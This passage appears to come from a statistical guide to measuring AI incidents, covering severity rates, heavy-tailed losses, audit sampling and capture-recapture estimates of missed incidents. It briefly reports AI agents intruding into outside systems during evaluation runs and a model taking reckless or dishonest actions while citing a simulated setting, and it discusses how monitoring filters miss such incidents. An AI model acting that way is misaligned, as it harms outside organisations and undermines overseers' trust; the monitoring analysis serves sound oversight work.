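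The simplest sound summary gives each severity class its own rate and interval. The number of severe incidents is Poisson, like the total number reported, if each incident independently has the same chance of being severe. This property, known as thinning, means that the exact interval for small counts applies unchanged to each class. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses thinning to model AI incidents that disrupt a service shared by several firms.

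The counts below are invented, for a developer that reviewed 500,000 runs.

| Class | Incidents | Rate per 100,000 runs | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8.0 | 5.7 to 10.9 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.4 | 1.2 to 4.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.12 to 1.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.74 |

Each interval can have only a 1.25% risk of error if all four are to be correct at once 95% of the time. This raises the upper limit for class 4 from 0.74 to 1.0.

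Rating errors do the most damage near the top of the scale, because the lower classes contain many more incidents. If a language model rates a tenth of the 12 class 2 incidents one class too high, it adds about one case to the three in class 3. Such errors are common. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored language models' factual errors from 0 to 4 and audited the scores assigned by other language models. About a third of those models' 2.0 scores were too high, compared with 14% for human raters. A developer with few severe incidents should therefore have people check all of them, as well as every incident in the class just below.

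The MIT tracker has no measure of exposure, so its data can be used to estimate the share of incidents in each class but not the rate. It puts 10 of the 1,498 incidents (0.7%, exact interval 0.3% to 1.2%) in class 5 for direct financial harm. The data include only incidents that people chose to submit to a database, and serious incidents are probably more likely to be submitted.

### What a heavy tail does to an average

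Where the size of each loss is known, the usual model for very uneven harm is the Pareto distribution. Above a minimum loss u, the chance that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (u / x)^α

The tail index α determines how quickly losses become rarer as their size increases. With α = 1.2, a loss ten times as large is about 16 times as rare. The mean is αu / (α − 1), or 6u in this case, although half of all losses are below 1.8u.

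The worst fraction q of incidents accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the expected harm. With α = 1.2, the worst 1% account for about 46%. About 60% of samples of 50 incidents contain none of that worst 1%, since 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.605, and the average loss in those samples is typically about 3.2u, little more than half the true mean. Collecting more incidents improves the estimate only slowly. Even in large samples, the average falls below the true mean about five times in six, and the occasional sample that contains a huge loss overshoots it by a wide margin.

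When the tail index is 2 or below, the variance is infinite, and when it is 1 or below, so is the mean. Real losses are finite, so in practice an infinite mean shows up as an average that keeps rising as incidents accumulate. With a tail index of 0.55, ten times as many incidents would typically raise the average almost sevenfold, so last year's average is a poor predictor of next year's.

### Estimating the tail index

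Small losses reveal little about large ones, so analysts usually fit the tail separately. The peaks-over-threshold method picks a threshold u, discards every loss below it and models the excess of each remaining loss over u. For most distributions that occur in practice, the excesses above a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy / σ)^(−1/ξ)

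Here σ is the scale parameter and ξ is the shape parameter. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, with index α = 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and when ξ is negative, the losses have a finite maximum.

Bruce Hill's 1975 estimator assumes a plain Pareto tail and needs only a calculator. If losses above a threshold u follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, then for a loss X above u, the natural logarithm of X / u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The analyst divides each of the k largest losses by the (k+1)th largest, averages the logarithms of these ratios and inverts the average to estimate α. Suppose the three largest losses are $900,000, $150,000 and $60,000, and the fourth is $45,000. The logarithms of the ratios are 3.00, 1.20 and 0.29, and average 1.50, so the estimated tail index is 0.67. An exact 95% interval multiplies the estimate by χ²(0.025;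 2k) / 2k and χ²(0.975; 2k) / 2k, which gives 0.14 to 1.6.

A few dozen losses still leave the tail index uncertain. With 30 losses above the threshold and an estimate of 1.2, the Hill interval runs from 0.81 to 1.7, so the mean may be finite or infinite. The generalised Pareto fit also has to estimate σ, so its approximate interval is wider, from 0.67 to 5.6. That range includes values that make the mean infinite and values that make both the mean and the variance finite. Showing that a tail index of 1.2 is above 1 takes about 130 losses above the threshold.

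These intervals also assume that the threshold is right. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary losses that do not follow the tail's pattern, and one that is too high leaves too few cases. Analysts often plot the estimate against k and look for a flat stretch, or use software to choose the threshold that brings the fitted curve closest to the data.

The choice of threshold can reverse a conclusion. Wang compared the size of 14 language models with how quickly their errors became rarer as severity increased. When a program chose the threshold for each model, larger models had heavier tails (a correlation of −0.56 between size and the slope of the tail). With one fixed threshold for all models, larger models had lighter tails (a correlation of +0.84). *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) finds that a Pareto tail adequately fits data on stolen identities above a threshold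 of about 70,000, while a lower threshold requires a more flexible curve.

### What longer records show

Records of costly nuclear power accidents go back to the 1950s. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) uses a dataset of 216 events, 125 of which cost more than $10 million, to estimate the tail index at three thresholds. The intervals in the table are what Hill's formula would give for the same estimates and counts.

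| Threshold | Events above it | Tail index | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 million | 64 | 0.49 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| $500 million | 31 | 0.76 | 0.52 to 1.05 |
| $1,640 million | 13 | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.92 |

The estimates of the tail exponent vary, but chance could explain the differences. Nearly all of the plausible values are below 1, where the mean is infinite. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) divides its nuclear record into five periods of 25 events each and finds the same kind of tail in all five.

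Researchers disagree about whether the largest accidents follow the same distribution as the rest. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) fits a tail index of 0.55 to damage above $20 million, but also considers a model with an even heavier tail, with an index of 0.4, above $1.1 billion. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest accidents are "dragon kings", outliers too big for the Pareto distribution that fits the rest. The 2023 analysis finds that a single Pareto tail is possible. If dragon kings exist, even a good fit to medium-sized accidents will understate the worst ones.

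Data breaches have tail indices just as low. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found that the index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, with a maximum breach size of about 200 million records. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) reports a similar fall for hacking, from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. It also finds that a lognormal distribution and a Pareto distribution with a maximum fit the recent breaches equally well. A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, so the data do not show whether the mean would be finite without that maximum.

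In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) found more than 150 cyber events with several victims in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured each event by its number of victims, weighted by year, because the claims did not show the full economic loss. Their fit gives a tail index of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. A lognormal distribution fitted slightly better, but not significantly. They extrapolated to an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data and expected one every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years across 10,000 resamples.

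No comparable fit to losses from AI incidents appears to exist as of December 2026. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, built their insurance model partly from simulated cases because insurers have no closed claim histories for AI agents. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) adds a heavy tail to data from older machinery and suggests having experts choose the tail's shape.

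Wang's study comes closest, but it covers scores for wrong answers rather than losses. Wang notes that the scale stops at 4, so it cannot support claims about how a tail behaves at extreme values. A pure Pareto-type curve was not the best fit for any of the 21 models. Wang also tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 for only four models and too low for the other 17. An analyst who extrapolates from minor AI incidents to disasters also risks underestimating, since disasters may happen under conditions absent from the minor incidents.

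### Why a mean needs an assumption

Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no procedure can guarantee 95% coverage for the mean and still give useful intervals if the true distribution could be any distribution with a finite mean. This difficulty therefore does not come from a poor choice of method.

If losses can be arbitrarily large, a valid upper confidence limit on the mean loss per run has to be infinite nearly all the time. Suppose 100,000 runs produce only small losses. Now suppose each run also has a one in 100 million chance of causing a $100 billion loss. This added risk raises the mean by $1,000 per run, yet 99.9% of batches of 100,000 runs would look exactly as they do without it. An interval that covers the higher mean must therefore include the extra $1,000 almost as often when the risk is absent. A rarer and larger loss could raise the mean by a million dollars,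 or any other amount, and be even harder to detect.

Because harm cannot be negative, a regulator can still show that average harm is at least a certain amount. With the betting method for bounded scores, the bettor can bet that average harm is higher than some candidate value, and an extremely harmful incident only increases the bettor's wealth. To show that average harm is at most a certain amount, the regulator has to assume some limit on the tail of the harm distribution.

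### What a bound on the variance buys

Suppose the variance of the losses is at most a known σ². Chebyshev's inequality then gives a 95% interval of about 4.5σ/√n on either side of the average of n losses. At 99.9% confidence the margin grows to 32σ/√n, because a single extreme loss can move the average a long way. For data with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, standard bounds give margins of 2.7σ/√n at 95% confidence and 3.9σ/√n at 99.9%.

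In 2012 Olivier Catoni showed that an estimator other than the average nearly achieves these smaller margins with only a finite variance. It passes each loss's distance from a candidate mean m through an influence function:

φ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and −ln(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0

Near zero, φ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary losses count in full. Large values count much less. For example, φ(10) is 4.1 and φ(1,000) is only 13. The estimate is the value of m at which the sum of φ(λ(X − m)) over all losses X is zero. λ controls how large a loss has to be before φ reduces its weight.

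Wang and Ramdas turned this estimator into a confidence sequence. After t losses, the 95% interval contains every m for which the sum of φ(λᵢ(Xᵢ − m)) lies within

± [σ² × (λ₁² + … + λₜ²) / 2 + ln 40]

The proof uses the same fair-game argument as other confidence sequences. After each loss X, a bettor's wealth is multiplied by e^(φ(λ(X − m)) − λ²σ²/2). If m is the true mean, λ(X − m) averages zero. Since e^(φ(x)) never exceeds 1 + x + x²/2, the expected value of e^(φ(λ(X − m))) is then at most 1 + λ²σ²/2. This is no more than e^(λ²σ²/2), so the bettor cannot expect a profit. A second game bets in the opposite direction, and in each game the bettor has at most a 2.5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 40.

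The interval's width shrinks roughly as 1/√t, apart from logarithmic factors. Wang and Ramdas simulated 2,000 series of 800 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution with finite variance. The confidence sequence stayed within its 5% error limit over the whole series, while Catoni's one-look interval, recomputed after every observation, exceeded that limit early. In another simulation, the sequence needed 246 observations to show that a mean was above zero, while dividing the permitted error among one-look intervals required 880. On normally distributed data, the sequence's intervals were about as narrow as those from the best methods designed for light tails.

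When the variance is infinite, Wang and Ramdas replace the variance bound with a bound v on the average of |X − μ|^p, where μ is the true mean and p is between 1 and 2. The function φ then uses |x|^p / p in place of x²/2. They demonstrate this on Pareto data with a tail index of 1.8, using p = 1.5 and v = 5. In *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance*, Bhatt, Fang and colleagues (2022) give a similar method whose sharper constant reduces the allowance for v in each step by about a third at p = 1.5.

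With a heavier tail, the interval narrows more slowly as incidents accumulate. Its width shrinks roughly as t^(−(p−1)/p), so halving it takes about four times as much data at p = 2 and eight times as much at p = 1.5. For Pareto losses, p must be below the tail index. If the index is 1.2, an analyst might choose p = 1.1, and halving the width would then take about 2,000 times as many incidents. If the index is 1 or below, no suitable p exists, because p must also be greater than 1.

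### Where the bound would come from

To use these methods, the analyst must know σ² or v beforehand, and cannot learn either from a few incidents. Suppose 49 incidents cost $10,000 each and one cost $1 million, for an average of $29,800. If the analyst assumes a standard deviation of at most $200,000, the Catoni-style upper limit for the mean is about $105,000, and it rises to $184,000 if the assumed bound is $400,000. The observed standard deviation of about $140,000 is compatible with both assumptions, but it would have been zero without the one large loss.

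More careful estimation cannot solve this problem. Bahadur and Savage proved that an analyst cannot construct a useful interval for the mean without an outside assumption. A reliable bound on the variance would make such an interval possible, so the analyst cannot get that bound from the incidents alone. The incidents can only show that a proposed bound is too low.

Expert judgement has a poor record here. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* compares safety analyses of nuclear plants with actual accidents. The analyses implied a tail index above 2, which means a finite variance, but the accidents suggested an index below 1. An engineer who took a variance bound from the safety analyses would have produced intervals that were narrow and far too low.

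Borrowing a bound from other fields is also difficult, because the tail-index estimates for nuclear accidents, data breaches and multi-victim cyber events are all below 1. Under a pure Pareto model, this means there is no finite mean for a Catoni-style interval to estimate. The method is most useful where a contract or a physical limit caps losses, for example at the balance of the accounts an agent can reach. For open-ended harm, it seems better to estimate something other than the mean.

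### Summaries that a few incidents can support

One option is to cap each loss X at a value C. The average of min(X, C) then has a known maximum, so the bounds for scores apply to it. Insurers routinely cap losses. In Xu and colleagues' model, the insured part of a loss S is min(max(S − D, 0), C), where D is the deductible and C the policy limit. The analyst has to state the cap with the result, because the part of the losses above it can be large. For Pareto losses with an index of 1.2, a cap at 1,000 times the minimum loss leaves out 21% of the mean.

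Quantiles can be estimated without capping losses. With 50 independent incidents, the 18th and 33rd smallest losses form an interval that contains the median at least 95% of the time, however heavy the tail is. Extreme quantiles require many more incidents, at least 299 for a 95% upper limit on the 99th percentile. Averaging the logarithms of losses also reduces the influence of large cases. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) does this for power cuts, because heavy tails make ordinary averages too variable. The median and the average logarithm both describe a typical incident well but barely reflect how bad the worst ones are.

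For a regulator, the chance of exceeding a stated loss is usually more useful. Each run either causes a loss above, say, $1 million or does not, so the exact interval for counts applies and the size of the largest loss makes no difference. If none of 500,000 runs caused such a loss, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.6 per 100,000. Some thresholds are already in law, such as SB 53's 50 people or $1 billion. A developer could show the shape of the tail without a model by reporting the rate at several thresholds. However, a count of losses above $1 million does not distinguish a $2 million loss from a $2 billion loss.

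Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb proposed a way to keep the mean. In a 2016 study of deaths in war, they pointed out that a war cannot kill more people than are alive, so the mean must be finite even if the data suggest otherwise. For losses y between a minimum L and a maximum H, they define

z = L − H × ln[(H − y) / (H − L)]

Transforming y into z hardly changes losses far below the upper limit H, but stretches those near H towards infinity. Because z has no upper limit, the analyst can fit a generalised Pareto distribution to it, then convert the result back into a finite mean for y. For large wars, this mean was considerably higher than the sample average.

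The answer depends on H, which the analyst again has to supply. The data-breach model of Wheatley and colleagues shows how much the maximum can affect the mean, although it cuts off a Pareto tail instead of transforming the losses. With their index of 0.37 and maximum of 200 million records, breaches above 50,000 records average about 5.7 million records. They expected the maximum to grow by half within five years, which would raise the average to 7.3 million even if the index stayed the same. For an AI system with access to much of the economy, H could be so high that the mean would mostly reflect the choice of H.

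### Adding up a year's harm

A regulator or insurer may need the total harm in a year, which combines how often incidents happen with how bad they are. The standard model is a compound Poisson total,

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where N is a Poisson count with mean μ and the losses are independent of each other and of N. The expected total is μ times the mean loss, and the variance is μ times the mean squared loss. Both can be infinite. The chance of at least one loss above x is 1 − e^(−μ × P(X > x)), which is finite for any tail.

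Suppose a developer had three incidents last year that each cost more than $10,000. To estimate severity, an analyst pools 20 such losses from several developers and gets a tail index of 1.2, which implies a mean loss of $60,000. At three incidents a year, the expected total is $180,000 a year, and the chance of at least one loss above $1 million in a year is 1.2%.

| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
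|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 0.62 | 3 | 8.8 |
| Tail index | 1.78 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Expected total per year | $14,000 | $180,000 | infinite |
| Chance of a loss above $1 million | 0.02% | 1.2% | 26% |

The low and high ends combine the limits of two 95% intervals, so the range between them contains the true value at least 90% of the time if the model holds. The chance of a large loss is about 1,500 times higher at the high end than at the low end. Uncertainty about the tail index contributes more to this range than uncertainty about the number of incidents, so an insurer would learn more from pooled loss records than from a better count of one developer's incidents.

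When losses have a heavy tail, a very large total usually comes from one very large loss. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* applies a heavy-tailed model to 388 nuclear plants, with 0.002 accidents above $20 million expected per plant each year, or 0.78 across all plants. Multiplying 0.78 by the chance that a given accident exceeds Fukushima's $166 billion gives 0.54%, which matches the study's figure for the chance that the whole year's damage exceeds that amount. The version with a heavier tail for the largest accidents gives 0.88%.

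The assumption that losses are independent is doubtful for AI. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty update could harm many customers at once. Xu and colleagues show that an insurer cannot remove the risk of such a shared failure by adding customers. For example, if a failure with a 1% annual probability raises the average loss per customer by $50,000, the standard deviation of that average stays near $5,000 however many customers the insurer adds. The analyst should therefore treat a shared failure as a single incident and add up the losses of all affected customers before fitting the tail.

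## Estimating the incidents a developer did not find

The estimates so far use only the incidents that a developer found. A developer can miss an incident by not searching the activity in which it happened, or by searching that activity without recognising the incident. Search coverage is the share of all incidents that lie within the searched activity, and is unrelated to the coverage of a confidence interval. Sensitivity is the share of incidents within the searched activity that the developer recognises. The detection probability d is the product of search coverage and sensitivity, so a developer with 90% search coverage and 80% sensitivity finds 72% of incidents.

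### Activity that nobody searched

Anthropic missed its fourth incident in July because its search for runs that could have reached the internet was incomplete. To disclose quickly, it had relied on AI agents to do this search, and they overlooked a set of runs that included the incident, so reading the selected runs more carefully would not have found it.

An analyst can estimate such a gap only with an inventory of all the activity, including runs that were not searched. The inventory should ideally come from an independent record, such as a log of computing jobs. A week before the fourth incident became public, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

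The same problem arises when a search covers all the records but looks for only some kinds of incident. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI systems that write medical notes, did not search for two categories of error and recorded them as "not measured" instead of zero. Anthropic's wider search looked for signs of internet access, so its clean result gives no information about incidents that did not involve the internet.

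### A filter followed by a closer review

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of transcripts closely, so developers search in two stages. A fast filter scans everything, and a slower, more accurate reviewer reads only what the filter flags. The search finds an incident only if both stages catch it, so its sensitivity is the filter's sensitivity multiplied by the reviewer's. If the filter flags 95% of incidents and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, the search finds about 86%.

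In Anthropic's wider search, the filter flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the flagged ones. The other 472 million or so did not get a closer review. There is good reason to expect few or no intrusions into outside systems among them, because such an intrusion requires internet access. But the search results cannot confirm this, because they exclude any incident the filter failed to flag.

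A random audit could. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic had people read 100,000 randomly chosen transcripts from the unflagged 472 million and they found no incidents. By the rule of three, the rate among unflagged transcripts could still be 3 in 100,000, which is about 14,000 missed incidents. (This counts each incident as one transcript.)

Ruling out even a small number of missed incidents requires auditing a large share of the unflagged transcripts. If the filter missed M incidents and the audit covers a fraction g of the unflagged transcripts, the chance that the audit contains none of them is about (1 − g)ᴹ. The audit sizes below make this chance 5%.

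| Missed incidents to rule out | Size of a clean random audit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 1.4 million |
| 100 or more | 14 million |
| 10 or more | 122 million |
| Any at all | 448 million |

These figures assume that the auditors recognise every incident they read. If they recognise 80%, the limit of 14,000 rises to about 18,000. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same adjustment in planning reviews of AI test transcripts. Reviewers who caught every flaw would need 59 clean transcripts to show that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain a given flaw. The paper uses about 75 for human reviewers, who are assumed to catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 for an automated scanner that catches half.

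An audit of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would be far more informative for its size. If people read 100,000 of those that Claude had cleared and found no incidents, the upper limit on incidents Claude had overlooked would be about 280. The audit would not test whether the filter had missed incidents.

### Auditing by suspicion score

Nearly all the transcripts reviewed in a simple random audit are harmless. If an automated monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score, the developer can sample high-scoring transcripts at a higher rate and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

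In stratified sampling, the developer divides the transcripts into groups, called strata, and audits a random sample from each. If stratum h has Nₕ transcripts and auditors find kₕ incidents among the nₕ they read, the estimated total and its variance are

M̂ = Σ Nₕ × kₕ / nₕ

Var(M̂) ≈ Σ Nₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ, where pₕ = kₕ / nₕ

Suppose auditors divide the unflagged transcripts into two strata, the 5 million highest-scoring and the remaining 467 million, and read 50,000 from each. Each incident they find in the high-scoring stratum then represents 100 incidents, and each one they find in the low-scoring stratum represents 9,340. If they find three incidents in the high-scoring stratum and none in the other, they would estimate 300 missed incidents, with a standard error of about 170. Finding one incident in the low-scoring stratum as well would raise the estimate to 9,640 and the standard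 error to about 9,300.

If this audit found no incidents, the upper limit would be about 28,000, twice the limit from a simple random audit of the same size, because only half of the audited transcripts came from the large stratum. A developer that wants to show that the total is low would therefore do better with a simple random sample. Sampling by score is better for finding incidents, and for estimating their number when most of them have high scores.

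Importance sampling gives each transcript its own chance of selection instead of dividing them into strata. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Adapted to a count of incidents, their weighted estimator and its variance are

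M̂ = (1/m) × Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

Var(M̂) ≈ Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ − M̂)² / [m(m − 1)]

Here m is the number of draws, yᵢ is 1 if draw i is an incident and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the chance of selecting that transcript on any one draw. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for sampling suspicious transcripts more often, so a poor score widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. This works only if every transcript has some chance of selection, so Pinterest's formula adds a small constant to every score.

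Very uneven weights waste data. Dobi and colleagues measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the stratified example above, the 100,000 audited transcripts have an effective sample size of about 51,000.

The gain depends on how well the score tracks the event. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (2017) explains that, in theory, the ideal sampler draws only from the rare events and has no error, but building it would require knowing where the events are. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that, in a test with 100 human labels, importance sampling reduced the error to about an eighth of that from random sampling, while stratified sampling did not reduce it. For new runs, a developer can also sample from an altered model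 that fails more often and reweight the results. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimated failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 this way, with up to about 1,000 labelled outputs.

Anthropic has used a weighted sample of its own training data to estimate how often Claude Mythos 5 took a reckless, dishonest or risky action and cited the simulated setting as justification. It graded episodes from several families of computer-use and website tasks, then weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. The estimated rate was 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training. A modest sample can measure rates this high, but intrusions into outside systems are far rarer.

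### Correcting for misses and false alarms

Automated reviewers miss incidents and also raise false alarms. If θ is the true share of transcripts that contain an incident, s is the reviewer's sensitivity and f is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, the share q that it flags in total is

q = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

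*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula to language models that grade other models' outputs, and estimates s and f from outputs that people have also labelled. The correction becomes unstable when s is close to f, because the reviewer then flags incidents only slightly more often than harmless transcripts.

When incidents are rare, correcting the count for a reviewer's errors gives unstable estimates, even if the reviewer is good. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of items break a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. AI intrusions are much rarer than that. Suppose a reviewer with 80% sensitivity flags 150 of 141,006 runs. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, about 141 flags are false and the corrected estimate is 11 incidents. At 0.09% the estimate is 29, and at 0.11% it is −6. People would have to check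 about 100,000 harmless runs to measure the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points.

It is much easier to have people check the 150 flags. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a language model to find records of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only to reports that an earlier filter had flagged. About 78% of the flagged reports were real cases, so small errors in the false-alarm rate no longer dominate the estimate. The correction cannot recover cases that the filter missed.

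When investigators confirm every flag, as Anthropic did with its reported incidents, f is effectively zero and the estimate is the confirmed count divided by the sensitivity. With four confirmed incidents and a sensitivity of 80%, the estimate is five. The data would still be compatible with as many as eight incidents in the searched activity, since a search with 80% sensitivity would find four or fewer of eight independent incidents about 6% of the time.

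The formula cannot correct for missed incidents if the reviewer flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a batch in a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, and concludes that a 0% rate from the automated judge puts no bound on the true rate without independent human data. An analyst who has separately measured the judge's sensitivity can divide the rule-of-three limit by that sensitivity to bound the true rate.

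### Adding a small human-checked sample

Prediction-powered inference combines machine labels for all transcripts with human labels for a random sample. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) gives the estimator for an average as

θ̂ = machine average over all transcripts + average of (human label − machine label) over the sample

The second term estimates the machine's bias, so the analyst does not need to know the machine's sensitivity or false-alarm rate. The error depends on how often the human and machine labels differ. When incidents are rare, even an accurate machine's labels can differ from human labels more often than incidents occur.

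For example, suppose a machine flags 2,000 of a million transcripts, and people check a random 10,000 of the million. They find five incidents, four of which the machine flagged. The machine also flagged 16 transcripts in the sample that were not incidents. The human labels alone give an estimate of 500 incidents in the million, with a standard error of about 220. Prediction-powered inference also gives 500, but its standard error is about 410, because the human and machine labels disagree on 17 transcripts, which is more than the number of incidents in the sample. If the sample had one false alarm instead of 16, and the machine had flagged 500 transcripts in total, the standard error would be about 140.

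A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the machine labels by a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen from the data to minimise the error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes it as

θ̂ = human average in the sample + λ × (machine average over all transcripts − machine average in the sample)

In the example with 16 false alarms, the best λ is about 0.2 and the standard error falls to about 205, slightly lower than with human labels alone. In large samples, PPI++ does no worse than human labels alone. However, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that prediction-powered inference can do worse than classical methods when there are very few labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15. For rare incidents even thousands of labels may be too few, because a sample in which the human and machine labels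 never disagree gives an estimated standard error of zero, as the Wald interval does when a sample contains no incidents.

### Planted cases

A developer can measure sensitivity directly by planting known cases among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. If the search finds 48 of 50 planted cases, the estimated sensitivity is 96%, with an exact 95% interval of 86% to 99.5%. If it finds all of 29 planted cases, the developer can be 95% confident that sensitivity on cases of that kind exceeds 90%.

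Real incidents may be harder to find than planted ones. People usually model planted cases on incidents they already know about, and the incidents a search has missed may look quite different. A planted case may also be short and unambiguous, whereas the runs in Anthropic's incidents went on for many hours. Dobi and colleagues similarly warn that convenient validation sets misstate a reviewer's error rates if the cases that matter most are systematically harder. They draw their validation cases from the same random sample as the data, but for AI intrusions such a sample would probably contain no incidents.

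Anthropic's wider search found all four of its known incidents, which served roughly as planted cases. That result would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%, even if the four incidents were independent and Anthropic had not known about them when it designed the search. Planted cases are more useful for showing that a search is poor than that it is good, since a search that misses many easy cases will probably miss real ones too.

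### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed cases from the overlap between two searches. The Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate fish numbers, and Frederick Lincoln arrived at it independently in 1930 while counting waterfowl. Suppose search A finds n₁ incidents, search B finds n₂, and m appear in both. If the searches are independent and every incident is equally easy to find, the share of A's incidents that B also finds, m / n₁, estimates B's sensitivity. Dividing B's count by this share gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total:

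N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m

In small samples this tends to be too high, and it is infinite when m is zero. Douglas Chapman's 1951 version reduces the bias:

N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

with a variance of about (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)].

For example, if one team finds ten incidents, another finds eight, and five of these are the same, the teams have found 13 in total. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 16, and Chapman's is 15.5 with a standard error of 2.4, so the teams have probably missed two or three.

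Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its wider search found the same three and one more. Both formulas estimate a total of exactly four, and Chapman's variance is zero. Taken literally, these results would mean that Anthropic had found every incident.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, point out that the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is misleading whenever one search's finds all lie within the other's, because both searches can still have missed the same items. Their Bayesian formula for the expected number missed is

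(n₁ − m + 1)(n₂ − m + 1) / m

which gives 0.67 for Anthropic's counts, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. This is a more sensible answer to the small-sample problem, but it still assumes independent searches.

Anthropic's searches were not independent. The company already knew about the July incidents when it designed the wider search, so finding them again was a poor test of whether that search would find an unknown incident. Both searches also focused on signs of internet access. This positive dependence increases the overlap between the searches and makes the estimated total too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes the same problem in Norwegian registers of deaths at work. When the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death, the examining physician probably does too, so the same cases tend to appear in several registers.

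Differences in how hard incidents are to find have the same effect, even if neither search influences the other. Suppose there are 20 incidents, and each search finds 80% of the ten easy ones but only 10% of the ten hard ones. On average, each search finds nine incidents and about 6.5 appear in both, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is around 12.5. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy incidents, which makes both searches look more sensitive than they are.

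The dependence between two searches cannot be measured from those searches alone, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* also uses a lower bound by the statistician Anne Chao that is less sensitive to dependence. For two searches, the formula squares the number of cases that only one search found, divides by four times the number that both found, and adds the result to the total number of cases found. For Anthropic, this gives a minimum of 4.1.

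An additional source is most useful if it detects incidents by different means. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluation environments. Such logs could reveal connections without relying on anyone's reading of a transcript. Complaints from affected organisations would be a weak source, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed anything.

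### Making the second search random

*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the independence problem by using a random sample, called an anchor stream, as the second search. Because records enter the sample at random, the first search does not need to be representative. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample after the first search ends, so that it cannot influence who takes part in that search. For AI transcripts, the auditors should also not know which ones the first search flagged.

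The simplest estimate is the number of new cases in the sample divided by the sampling fraction, plus the number of cases found in the first search. Doerfler and colleagues applied a slightly more precise version to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 confirmed recurrences. A random sample of 200 patients contained 31 recurrences, 19 of them new. This gave an estimated total of 161.5, with a 95% interval of 130 to 204, so the hospital reports had captured only about 40% of recurrences. Chapman's formula gave a similar estimate of 159, but with a wider interval of 120 to 263.

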